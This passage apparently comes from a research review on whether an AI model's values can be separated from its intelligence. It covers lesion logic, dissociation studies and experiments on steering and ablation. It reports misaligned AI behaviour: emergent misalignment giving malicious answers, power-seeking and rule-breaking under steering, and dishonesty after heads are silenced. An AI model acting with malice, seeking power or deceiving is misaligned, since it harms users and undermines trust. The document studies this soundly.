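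For a drive, researchers could combine these controls by making many random lesions of different sizes and plotting the drive measure against overall ability. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that random lesions that lower the average battery score by 1 point leave the model protecting between 80 and 88 per cent of customers. If a targeted lesion also lowers the score by 1 point but leaves the model protecting only 30 per cent, general damage is an unlikely explanation. If it leaves the model protecting 82 per cent, the result is within the range for random lesions and gives no evidence of a dissociation.

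A lesion that has no effect proves little, though. When Roll's team moved to a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when they ablated several layers together. Other parts of a large model may compensate for the ablated one, so if one lesion failed to remove the model's concern for others, that would not show that the concern is inseparable from its intelligence.

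The study also offers evidence on whether findings about brains transfer to models. Some lesions produced symptoms slightly resembling a human type of aphasia, but the differences were much larger than the similarities. Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2 per cent of the human texts and 0.3 per cent of the damaged models' answers. The models got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4 per cent of answers, compared with 10.9 per cent for people, although always choosing the most likely next token probably increased the models' repetition. Speech specialists labelled a smaller set of texts, in which 50 of 306 human samples and none of the 255 model samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome.

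Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia reflects how human brains are organised, rather than how any language system must break down. Language is what models and people most obviously share, so if damage affects even language differently in the two, we should not assume that drives will fail in the same way.

### What behaviour cannot settle

All the tests so far rely on a model's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot determine a unique division between what an agent wants and how it chooses its actions. They study how a machine could infer people's preferences by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent.

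They describe an agent's behaviour by a policy *π*, which specifies an action for every situation. Its wants are a function *R* that gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. (They call *R* a reward function, but it represents what the agent wants, not a score that developers assign in training.) A planner *p* is anything that turns wants into a policy, however cleverly or foolishly. The theorem says that

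for every policy *π* and every *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*.

The pharmacy model shows why this matters. Suppose it meets only safe orders and dangerous ones, and it can ship an order or hold it. It always ships the safe ones and holds the dangerous ones. Each of these descriptions predicts that behaviour perfectly:

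| Description | What the model wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Pure habit | Nothing: every action has value 0 | It follows a fixed rule |
| Competent concern | Shipping safe orders and holding dangerous ones have value 1, other actions 0 | It picks the action with the highest value |
| Incompetent malice | Shipping safe orders and holding dangerous ones have value −1, other actions 0 | It picks the action with the lowest value |

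More observation will not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, including what it would say if asked about its motives.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest description doesn't favour the sensible one over incompetent malice, even though nobody would take incompetent malice seriously. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the malicious description is about as simple as the concerned one. Descriptions like the three in the table are also among the shortest that fit any given behaviour. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible description is the shortest.

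They also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic description of a person is longer than these, because it has to specify all the person's biases. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Suppose researchers ablate some weights and the pharmacy model starts shipping dangerous orders as well. The ablation may have removed the model's drive to protect customers, or it may have left the drive intact and caused a fault that makes the model choose the wrong action in exactly these cases. A good score on the capability battery favours the first explanation only if the model uses the same planning abilities to protect customers as it does to plan routes. This is plausible, but it is an assumption, and the definition of selectivity depends on it.

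Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They point out that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want. Someone who judges that J.S. didn't care about the woman in the wheelchair is relying on a lifetime of experience with people whose brains are much like J.S.'s. We have less reason to trust the same assumptions when we judge a language model.

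The theorem concerns only behaviour, so evidence from inside a network may help. Suppose researchers found a feature that represented danger to the customer and influenced the model's plans in many tasks. A fixed rule for handling orders would then be a poor explanation of its behaviour. Researchers would still have to decide what internal activity counts as wanting something, but they would have far fewer explanations to consider.

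### Double dissociations without separate parts

Even if researchers accept these assumptions, a convincing double dissociation between concern and planning might not show that the model has a separate part for each. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), for example, describes a neural network that read words aloud by way of their meanings and had no separate parts for different kinds of word.

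The network was modelled on people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which someone may read "forest" as "tree". One patient, C.A.V., could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while another, P.W., could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. This difference looks like evidence that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

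Plaut's network had learned to read 40 words. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with small layers in between. Some connections led from the letters towards the meaning, and others formed a "clean-up" loop that turned a rough meaning into an exact one. Damage to the connections from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while damage to the loop mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

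The explanation is that concrete words have more features of meaning. "Rope" brings to mind a shape, a texture and several uses, while "hope" brings to mind much less. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the richer words made better use of the loop and so relied less on the direct connections. Both kinds of word used both routes, but to different degrees.

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two places that Plaut damaged made different contributions, so they could loosely be called modules. In Bullinaria's simulations with Nick Chater, damage to networks whose knowledge was fully spread out produced only single dissociations, provided the networks were large enough. In small networks, a single unit can matter so much that losing it produces a dissociation by accident.

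Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, note that random damage to either set of connections in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They then built a simpler network, trained ten versions of it on 80 words, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from sound to meaning. Damage to this one set of connections produced double dissociations at every level tested. Damage within the meaning layer, by contrast, impaired only concrete words.

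In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) suggest that some apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers make 1,000 random lesions, the most extreme result in each direction will typically be more than three standard deviations from the average. Anyone who publishes only those two results will seem to have found a striking double dissociation. Studies of models can avoid this by reporting every lesion, which is impossible with patients because doctors are more likely to write up unusual cases.

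Unequal practice can mislead in a similar way. Bullinaria found that as damage to a network increases, frequently practised abilities last longer. If post-training included many refusals of dangerous requests but few difficult planning problems, planning might fail first under any kind of damage. The model's caution would then look like a separate, robust drive, even though it lasted longer only because it had been practised more.

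A double dissociation would be poor evidence that a model is divided like the brain in Byrnes's theory. But if an intervention reliably removes a model's concern for others and leaves its other abilities intact, then high ability without concern is possible in that kind of system, however the network is organised.

### Using a part that was never there

Researchers can do without a targeted lesion when they already know that a model lacks something people have. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used this idea to study how people name pictures. One theory holds that a speaker first chooses a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. A model that reads images and writes text has to choose words, but it has no stage for assembling sounds.

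Before looking at the patients' data, the team therefore predicted that adding random noise to the model's weights would cause it to make mistakes of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures as patients do. They expected its mistakes of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", to fall on different pictures. They tested these predictions with 175 pictures, 88 patients and about 37 million attempts by the model.

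Pictures that often produced a given type of response in patients tended to produce it in the model too for six of the eight types, including correct answers, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations were weaker for similar-sounding real words (0.11) and for invented words that sounded nothing like the right one (0.08), as the team had predicted. Rarity doesn't explain the difference, because similar-sounding words were more than twice as common as mistakes of meaning, which were among the six types that matched.

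Invented words that *did* sound like the right one also matched (0.35), which complicates the result because they seem to depend on sound. The team had said in advance that this type might or might not match, so the theory was not refuted, but it made clear predictions for only six of the eight types. English spelling also carries a good deal of information about sound, so a model trained on text has some of that information.

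Someone could try the same approach with drives. A language model has no hypothalamus, no stomach and no innate circuit for compassion. We would then expect it to resemble people where behaviour depends on knowledge, and to differ from them where behaviour depends on a circuit it lacks.

The difficulty is that a model can imitate the effects of a drive it lacks. Text contains little about how the mouth and brain assemble sounds, but many descriptions of hungry, frightened and compassionate people. A model can learn from these to write that a character who has missed lunch is irritable, even though nothing in the model needs food. Its resemblance to people would then not be evidence about the missing circuit. The method would work best for effects of a drive that people seldom write about, such as the split-second timing of K.D.'s eye movements when money was at stake.

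A language model that passed demanding tests of concern for others would show that a system can acquire something that works like this drive without the innate circuits that supply it in people. A failure would be less informative, because it might be due to the missing circuits, the training data, the post-training or a lack of ability. To find out whether the missing circuits were the reason, developers would have to give a similar model an artificial version of them and see whether it then passed.

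## What have experiments on language models found?

Researchers can change how a language model behaves while leaving most of its test scores roughly unchanged. So far they have mainly changed dispositions, such as how readily a model refuses a request, or just the words it tends to use. Nobody seems to have identified something in a model that passes the tests for a drive, removed it, and then checked a wide range of abilities. Other experiments have found that changing one of a model's traits or judgements also changes several others.

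### Changing one behaviour at little cost

Methods for altering a model's behaviour often damage its abilities as well. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, tried to limit the damage by building protection for general ability into the method itself. They worked on neurons, the individual units in a network's feed-forward layers, and multiplied the activity of each neuron by its own number. For neuron *j* this number is

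*α*ⱼ = 1 + *c* × *g*ⱼ / (*F*ⱼ + *λ*).

Here *g*ⱼ estimates how much turning the neuron up would promote the target behaviour, for example by making the model more likely to write "unethical" in reply to a harmful request. *F*ⱼ estimates how much the same change would disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text. *λ* keeps the fraction from becoming huge when *F*ⱼ is close to zero, and *c* sets the overall strength. The largest adjustments therefore go to neurons that strongly affect the target behaviour but have little effect on ordinary text.

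Wu and colleagues measured general ability as the average of three tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. All the figures are percentages.

| Model | Unwanted behaviour | Rate before and after | Ability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Complying with harmful requests | 15.50 → 1.75 | 74.48 → 73.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | Toxic text | 19.17 → 1.00 | 74.48 → 74.96 |
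| Qwen3-4B | False answers | 32.50 → 29.75 | 74.79 → 74.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | Complying with harmful requests | 14.00 → 1.00 | 68.87 → 65.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Toxic text | 37.33 → 16.50 | 36.48 → 37.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False answers | 17.75 → 0.75 | 73.07 → 73.01 |

In five of the six cases, average ability changed by less than 2 points, the tolerance suggested earlier for a selective change. None of the behaviours changed by 25 points, but in four cases the behaviour could not have fallen that far because it started below 25%. A small average drop can also include a larger drop on one test. Qwen3-4B's average drop of 1.11 points, for example, could be a drop of 3.3 points on one test and none on the others.

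The results for other methods show why researchers need to test ability. AurA, a method designed to reduce toxic text, cut Qwen3-4B's compliance with harmful requests to zero. But the model's average ability fell from 74 to 14 per cent, so it had probably stopped giving useful answers to any requests. A method called H-Neurons nearly eliminated false answers in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model's ability fell by 17 points.

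Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version of their method, which picked neurons only by their effect on the target behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced compliance about as much as the full method did, but ability fell by 8.56 points instead of 3.56. Some neurons therefore seem to contribute to both the target behaviour and general ability, and the full method can partly avoid them.

A slight general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the changes in behaviour. Another method, CAA, lowered Qwen3-4B's ability by more than 9 points but hardly changed how often the model complied. This is only a rough substitute for a random lesion, because CAA and the other comparison methods were all aimed at some behaviour.

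The experiment comes close to meeting the selectivity criteria, but it may have changed only a habit of speech. The method makes certain words more or less likely, and a model can say that something is unethical without being motivated to prevent it. The false answers raise a similar problem. Llama-3.1-8B went from 71 false answers in 400 to 3, but Wu and colleagues taught "I don't know" as one of the correct answers, so the model may have become more cautious. Qwen3-4B gave only 11 fewer false answers, which could be chance. Wu and colleagues note that hallucination is intertwined with what a model knows, which may make it harder to change separately.

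### Values from training and values from a prompt

A prompt can make a model act on a value that it would not otherwise express. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether prompted values involve the same internal activity as the values a model expresses unprompted. They used ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and tradition.

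For each value, the team collected a model's answers to real users' questions and sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. They averaged the model's internal activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for that value. They did this once with no special instructions and once with a system prompt telling the model to prioritise the value.

The two directions overlapped. To find out what the unprompted direction **v** contributes by itself, the team removed the part it shares with the prompted direction **w**:

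**v** − (**v** · **w** / **w** · **w**) **w**.

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with each direction and gave it a questionnaire about its values, scored from 1 to 6. Across five languages, the unprompted direction raised the score for the matching value by an average of 1.74 points, and the prompted direction raised it by 2.21. Removing the overlap between the two directions reduced these gains to 0.47 and 1.62. Most of the unprompted direction's effect therefore came from what it shared with the prompted one, but the prompt also added an effect that the two did not share.

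The prompt seems to have added a general tendency to follow instructions. The difference between the two directions was similar for all ten values, and steering along the average difference also made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in a translation task. So when a model is told to be callous, its behavior partly reflects greater obedience as well as less concern for others.

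Han and colleagues chose the strongest steering that lowered scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, by less than 5 points. This limit is more than twice the tolerance of 2 points, and a single test cannot show that planning or other abilities were preserved. They also tested steering outside questionnaires, on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made of text adventure games. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and rule violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. A model's choices in a game are better evidence of a motive than its answers about itself, although the game still consists of text.

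The benevolence directions also resembled directions for altruism and forgiveness built with the method from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or flattery. They found that steering a finished model away from an unwanted trait could lower its MMLU score, while steering during further training did less harm. The loss in ability therefore depends partly on how and when researchers change the trait, so a large loss under one method does not show that the trait and the ability are inseparable.

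### Silencing the parts linked to honesty

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) almost silenced selected attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. This is closer to a lesion than steering is, and they compared it with random damage. To select heads for honesty, they trained a simple classifier on each head's activity alone to tell honest answers from dishonest ones, then chose the 15 per cent of heads whose classifiers did best. They did the same for helpfulness and four other qualities.

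The table gives the percentage of answers that another AI model judged honest.

| Model | Intact | Random heads silenced | Honesty heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 41 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 37 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 | 57 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68 | 51 | 34 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 62 | 55 | 37 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 56 | 48 | 26 |

In every model, silencing the honesty heads did 12 to 36 points more harm than silencing the same number of random heads. Helpfulness and coherence followed the same pattern, but wordiness barely changed. This is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered.

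It is less clear that the models lost honesty. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, such as conspiracy theories. A model that no longer knows the right answer will fail this test even if it tries to tell the truth. The same doubt applies to the case of J.S.

Ma and colleagues tested general ability on two collections of ordinary text and found no observable difference after silencing the heads for honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness. But they also found none after silencing random heads, even though doing so had cut Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA score by 20 points. Because the test missed damage that large, it can't show that knowledge and reasoning survived. The three sets of heads also overlap a good deal, so silencing one set affects the other two qualities.

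### Knowing without acting

S.M. knew that snakes were dangerous but did not keep away from them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes something loosely similar in Gemma 2-2B, a small language model. The model made up answers to about 70 per cent of one set of questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could perfectly separate questions about invented things from questions about real ones.

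The team compared a direction that distinguishes invented things from real ones with a direction that makes the model decline to answer. They measured the angle *θ* between the two directions **a** and **b** by its cosine:

cos *θ* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The directions for detecting a false premise and for acting on it had a cosine of 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean perpendicular directions). Three other models had similar values, up to 0.20. Adding a detection direction built from Gemma's own activity made the model invent more answers.

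Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction worked much better. Gemma then declined to answer 73 per cent of questions about obviously invented things, up from 40, and 60 per cent of questions with subtler false premises, up from 13. It wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. The model had enough information to avoid many of its mistakes but was not using it.

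Galeone and colleagues describe a double dissociation between detecting and acting. Gemma detects invented things but usually answers questions about them anyway, while Llama 3.2-1B declines every such question, even though its detection direction is also nearly perpendicular to its refusal direction. Neuropsychologists would not call this a double dissociation, because it compares two different models and Llama has not lost the ability to detect invented things. Llama answers real questions and declines invented ones, so the detected information must somehow affect its answers. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge this but do not establish how it happens.

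The result is better described as a single dissociation between having information and using it, neither of which is clearly a drive. But it shows that a model can represent a fact that should change its behaviour and still behave as if it lacked that information.

### When narrow training changes a whole character

In the experiments so far, researchers tried to change one thing at a time. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that even very narrow training can change much more. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

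Training on insecure code did not produce the wider change when the user in the examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone therefore does not explain the change. The model seems to have picked up what the original examples implied about the person writing the code, as one would expect if training selects among characters learned from human writing.

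However, the things that changed together were mostly dispositions, and the model could still write fluently about them. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found stronger evidence of this by training models on other narrow data, such as bad medical advice. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of their answers were coherent, compared with 67 per cent for an earlier model of this kind.

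Checking coherence is a much weaker test than running a set of capability tests, since a model can write clearly and still have become worse at mathematics. Even so, the comparison suggests that the broad change in character doesn't depend on damage to the model's language. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence against the idea that researchers can easily remove a single motive from a model, but it is much weaker evidence that a model needs good motives to be capable.

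### Moral judgements that affect other judgements

Most people can agree that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something terrible. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also distinguish between different kinds of "good". They wrote 17 sentences about very moral or very immoral acts and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. Another 68 sentences each mentioned a background object, such as a cheap or expensive watch worn by a nurse at a kidney donation.

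People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.39 in the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages.

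Morality had a larger effect on the models' ratings of economic value. Qwen2.5-7B's economic ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings but only 0.24 with real prices. For GPT-5.4 nano the figures were 0.46 and 0.60, so its ratings tracked price more closely than morality. Grammar and price had little effect on the models' ratings of morality, though morality affected their ratings of both.

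The human comparison is weaker for prices than for grammar. Cho and colleagues did not ask people to rate economic value, and people might also be swayed if asked. They instead compared people's moral ratings with shop prices, which again gave a correlation of 0.05. The rating scale ran from about zero to over a million dollars, which leaves little room between a $25 watch and a $7,500 one. Some models may have rated the economic value of the act rather than the item, and an act such as giving villages clean water is worth a great deal.

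Immoral acts and bad grammar are both rare in text, so Cho and colleagues also tested whether the models were just reacting to unusual sentences. Rarity is not the main explanation, because the correlation between moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5-7B was still 0.40 when they matched the sentences for predictability.

This looks like evidence that values and cognition are inseparable in some models, but another result suggests otherwise. Cho and colleagues found the direction in the models' activity that represents morality and reversed it. The models' moral ratings then matched people's less well, but the confusion with other kinds of value went away. The intervention therefore weakened moral judgement while improving other judgements. However, moral judgement is itself part of cognition, so the finding leaves open whether concern for others is separable from cognition.

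### Shared parts for understanding people

If concern for others depends on understanding them, removing the concern might damage the understanding. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, studied two abilities involved in understanding others. Theory of mind means working out what others believe, want or feel. Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, such as recognising that "Lovely weather" is sarcastic when said in a storm.

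In a study of 48 language models, those better at theory of mind also tended to be better at pragmatic reasoning, with a correlation of 0.68. To find out whether the two abilities share parts, the researchers looked for units that responded differently to stories about beliefs than to similar stories without them. They then zeroed as many as 1 per cent of all units in 20 models. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the units whose responses had differed least.

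Removing the theory-of-mind units damaged both abilities slightly more than removing the control units did. On the scale of the team's regression, theory of mind fell by 0.25 when the theory-of-mind units were removed, 0.06 more than when the control units were removed. If we take these estimates at face value, removing the supposedly irrelevant control units did about three-quarters as much harm to theory of mind.

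General language ability did not clearly fall, but the uncertainty was large, and the results did not establish that the targeted lesions impaired pragmatic reasoning more than language. The lesions also impaired entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where things are and what has happened to them. A model needs this ability to understand, for example, that Tom will look for his keys where he left them even though someone has moved them. The shared units may therefore support a more basic skill than understanding minds.

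These results give some reason to expect that a lesion aimed at concern for others could also impair social understanding. However, they cover two cognitive abilities, neither of which involves caring about others. A swindler needs both abilities, so a model could keep the parts they share and still lack concern for others.

### Do values change with model size?

Researchers can test the independence claim by comparing models of different sizes. Size is a rough stand-in for intelligence because, among models trained the same way, larger ones usually do better on tests.

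Some of the entanglement described above does not seem to depend on model size. Cho and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of parameters and how strongly a model's moral ratings tracked its ratings of grammar (0.03) or economic value (−0.08). Models from the same family tended to be similar, which suggests that training matters more. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference between small, medium and large models in the effects of their lesions. But size may affect how easily researchers can change a model. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had nearly the same angle between detection and refusal as the smaller version, but was harder to steer.

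The values that models appear to hold are also fairly consistent. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 44 models a series of questions with possible answers and asked how similar each answer was to the model's own thoughts. The models generally gave more weight to benevolence, security and self-direction than to tradition, power and achievement. The study also reports some effects of model size.

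To choose the answers, the researchers asked an average of 46 people the same question about each one. For example, they kept an answer as a measure of benevolence if people's agreement with it tended to rise or fall with their benevolence score on a standard questionnaire. This is a sensible way to measure people's values, but applying it to a model assumes that agreement means the same thing in models as in people, which is also a transfer from humans to AI.

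In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between outcomes. They found that more capable models chose more consistently and had preferences more similar to one another. If this is right, a model's capability partly predicts its stated preferences, which counts against the claim that the two are independent.

Large models may have similar values largely because they learn from similar text and their developers train them to be similar kinds of assistant, rather than because of intelligence itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would need models of different sizes trained towards different values. If the large models kept those values as firmly as the small ones did, that would support the view that values are independent of intelligence. If the large models drifted towards the same values anyway, that would be much stronger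 evidence against this view than the convergence of today's assistants.

Finding no relationship between model size and benevolence would also be easy to misread. If every model, large or small, gave benevolence the same high priority, size would not predict benevolence, as the independence claim says, but only because the models didn't differ. That result would hardly support the fear that highly capable systems will be indifferent to people.

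### Do models have anything like motivation?

K.D. had a normal IQ but little motivation to use it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar to motivation in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five were well behind the best models of 2026. The researchers asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated it was to do various tasks.

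The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion. The type of task explained 68 per cent of the variation in ratings. The models gave similar ratings when asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88. The ratings are therefore not random, but a model could produce them just from learned information about which tasks people find boring.

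The choices are more informative. In separate sessions, the team had each model choose between two tasks and do the one it picked. Models tended to pick the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had scored 12 points higher on average. Ratings also predicted how well the models did (correlations between 0.33 and 0.41) and how much effort they seemed to make (0.31 to 0.44), as judged by an AI model reading the answers.

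Models' motivation ratings and performance might go together partly because both reflect ability, since a model may be better at some tasks than others. People write more enthusiastically about things they do well, and a model could have learned the same association. In the models' own reports, a factor combining mastery with a lack of fear had a correlation of 0.80 with overall motivation.

Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence or two before the task. Offering $1,000 for success raised the models' ratings and made them more likely to choose the task. When the models were told that the task was probably too hard and that there was no point in trying, their ratings, effort and performance fell. The encouraging messages had no consistent effect on performance.

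A prompt does not change a model's weights, so the models must still have had the ability when their performance fell. In this respect they resemble K.D. But a model told that there is no point in trying hard may be following an instruction. A language model also has no use for $1,000, so its response to the reward looks more like an imitation of people than a desire for anything the money could buy.

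None of these experiments applies all three tests proposed earlier to a supposed drive. The steering experiments by Han and colleagues do best on persistence across contexts, since the same directions affected questionnaires, free-form answers and games. They also used dilemmas between conflicting values, but a model gives up nothing by writing in favour of benevolence. Nobody tested whether the model would find another way to help someone when the usual way was blocked.

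Researchers could easily extend Nahum and colleagues' choice experiment to test for a dissociation between drives and cognition. They could offer a model a choice between a task that helps someone and a task that earns a higher score, and raise the difference in score until the model switches to the higher-scoring task. They could then steer the model away from benevolence and repeat the test. If the model switched at a much smaller difference but still planned and reasoned as well as before, the result would be closer to a human dissociation than the results of any experiment above.
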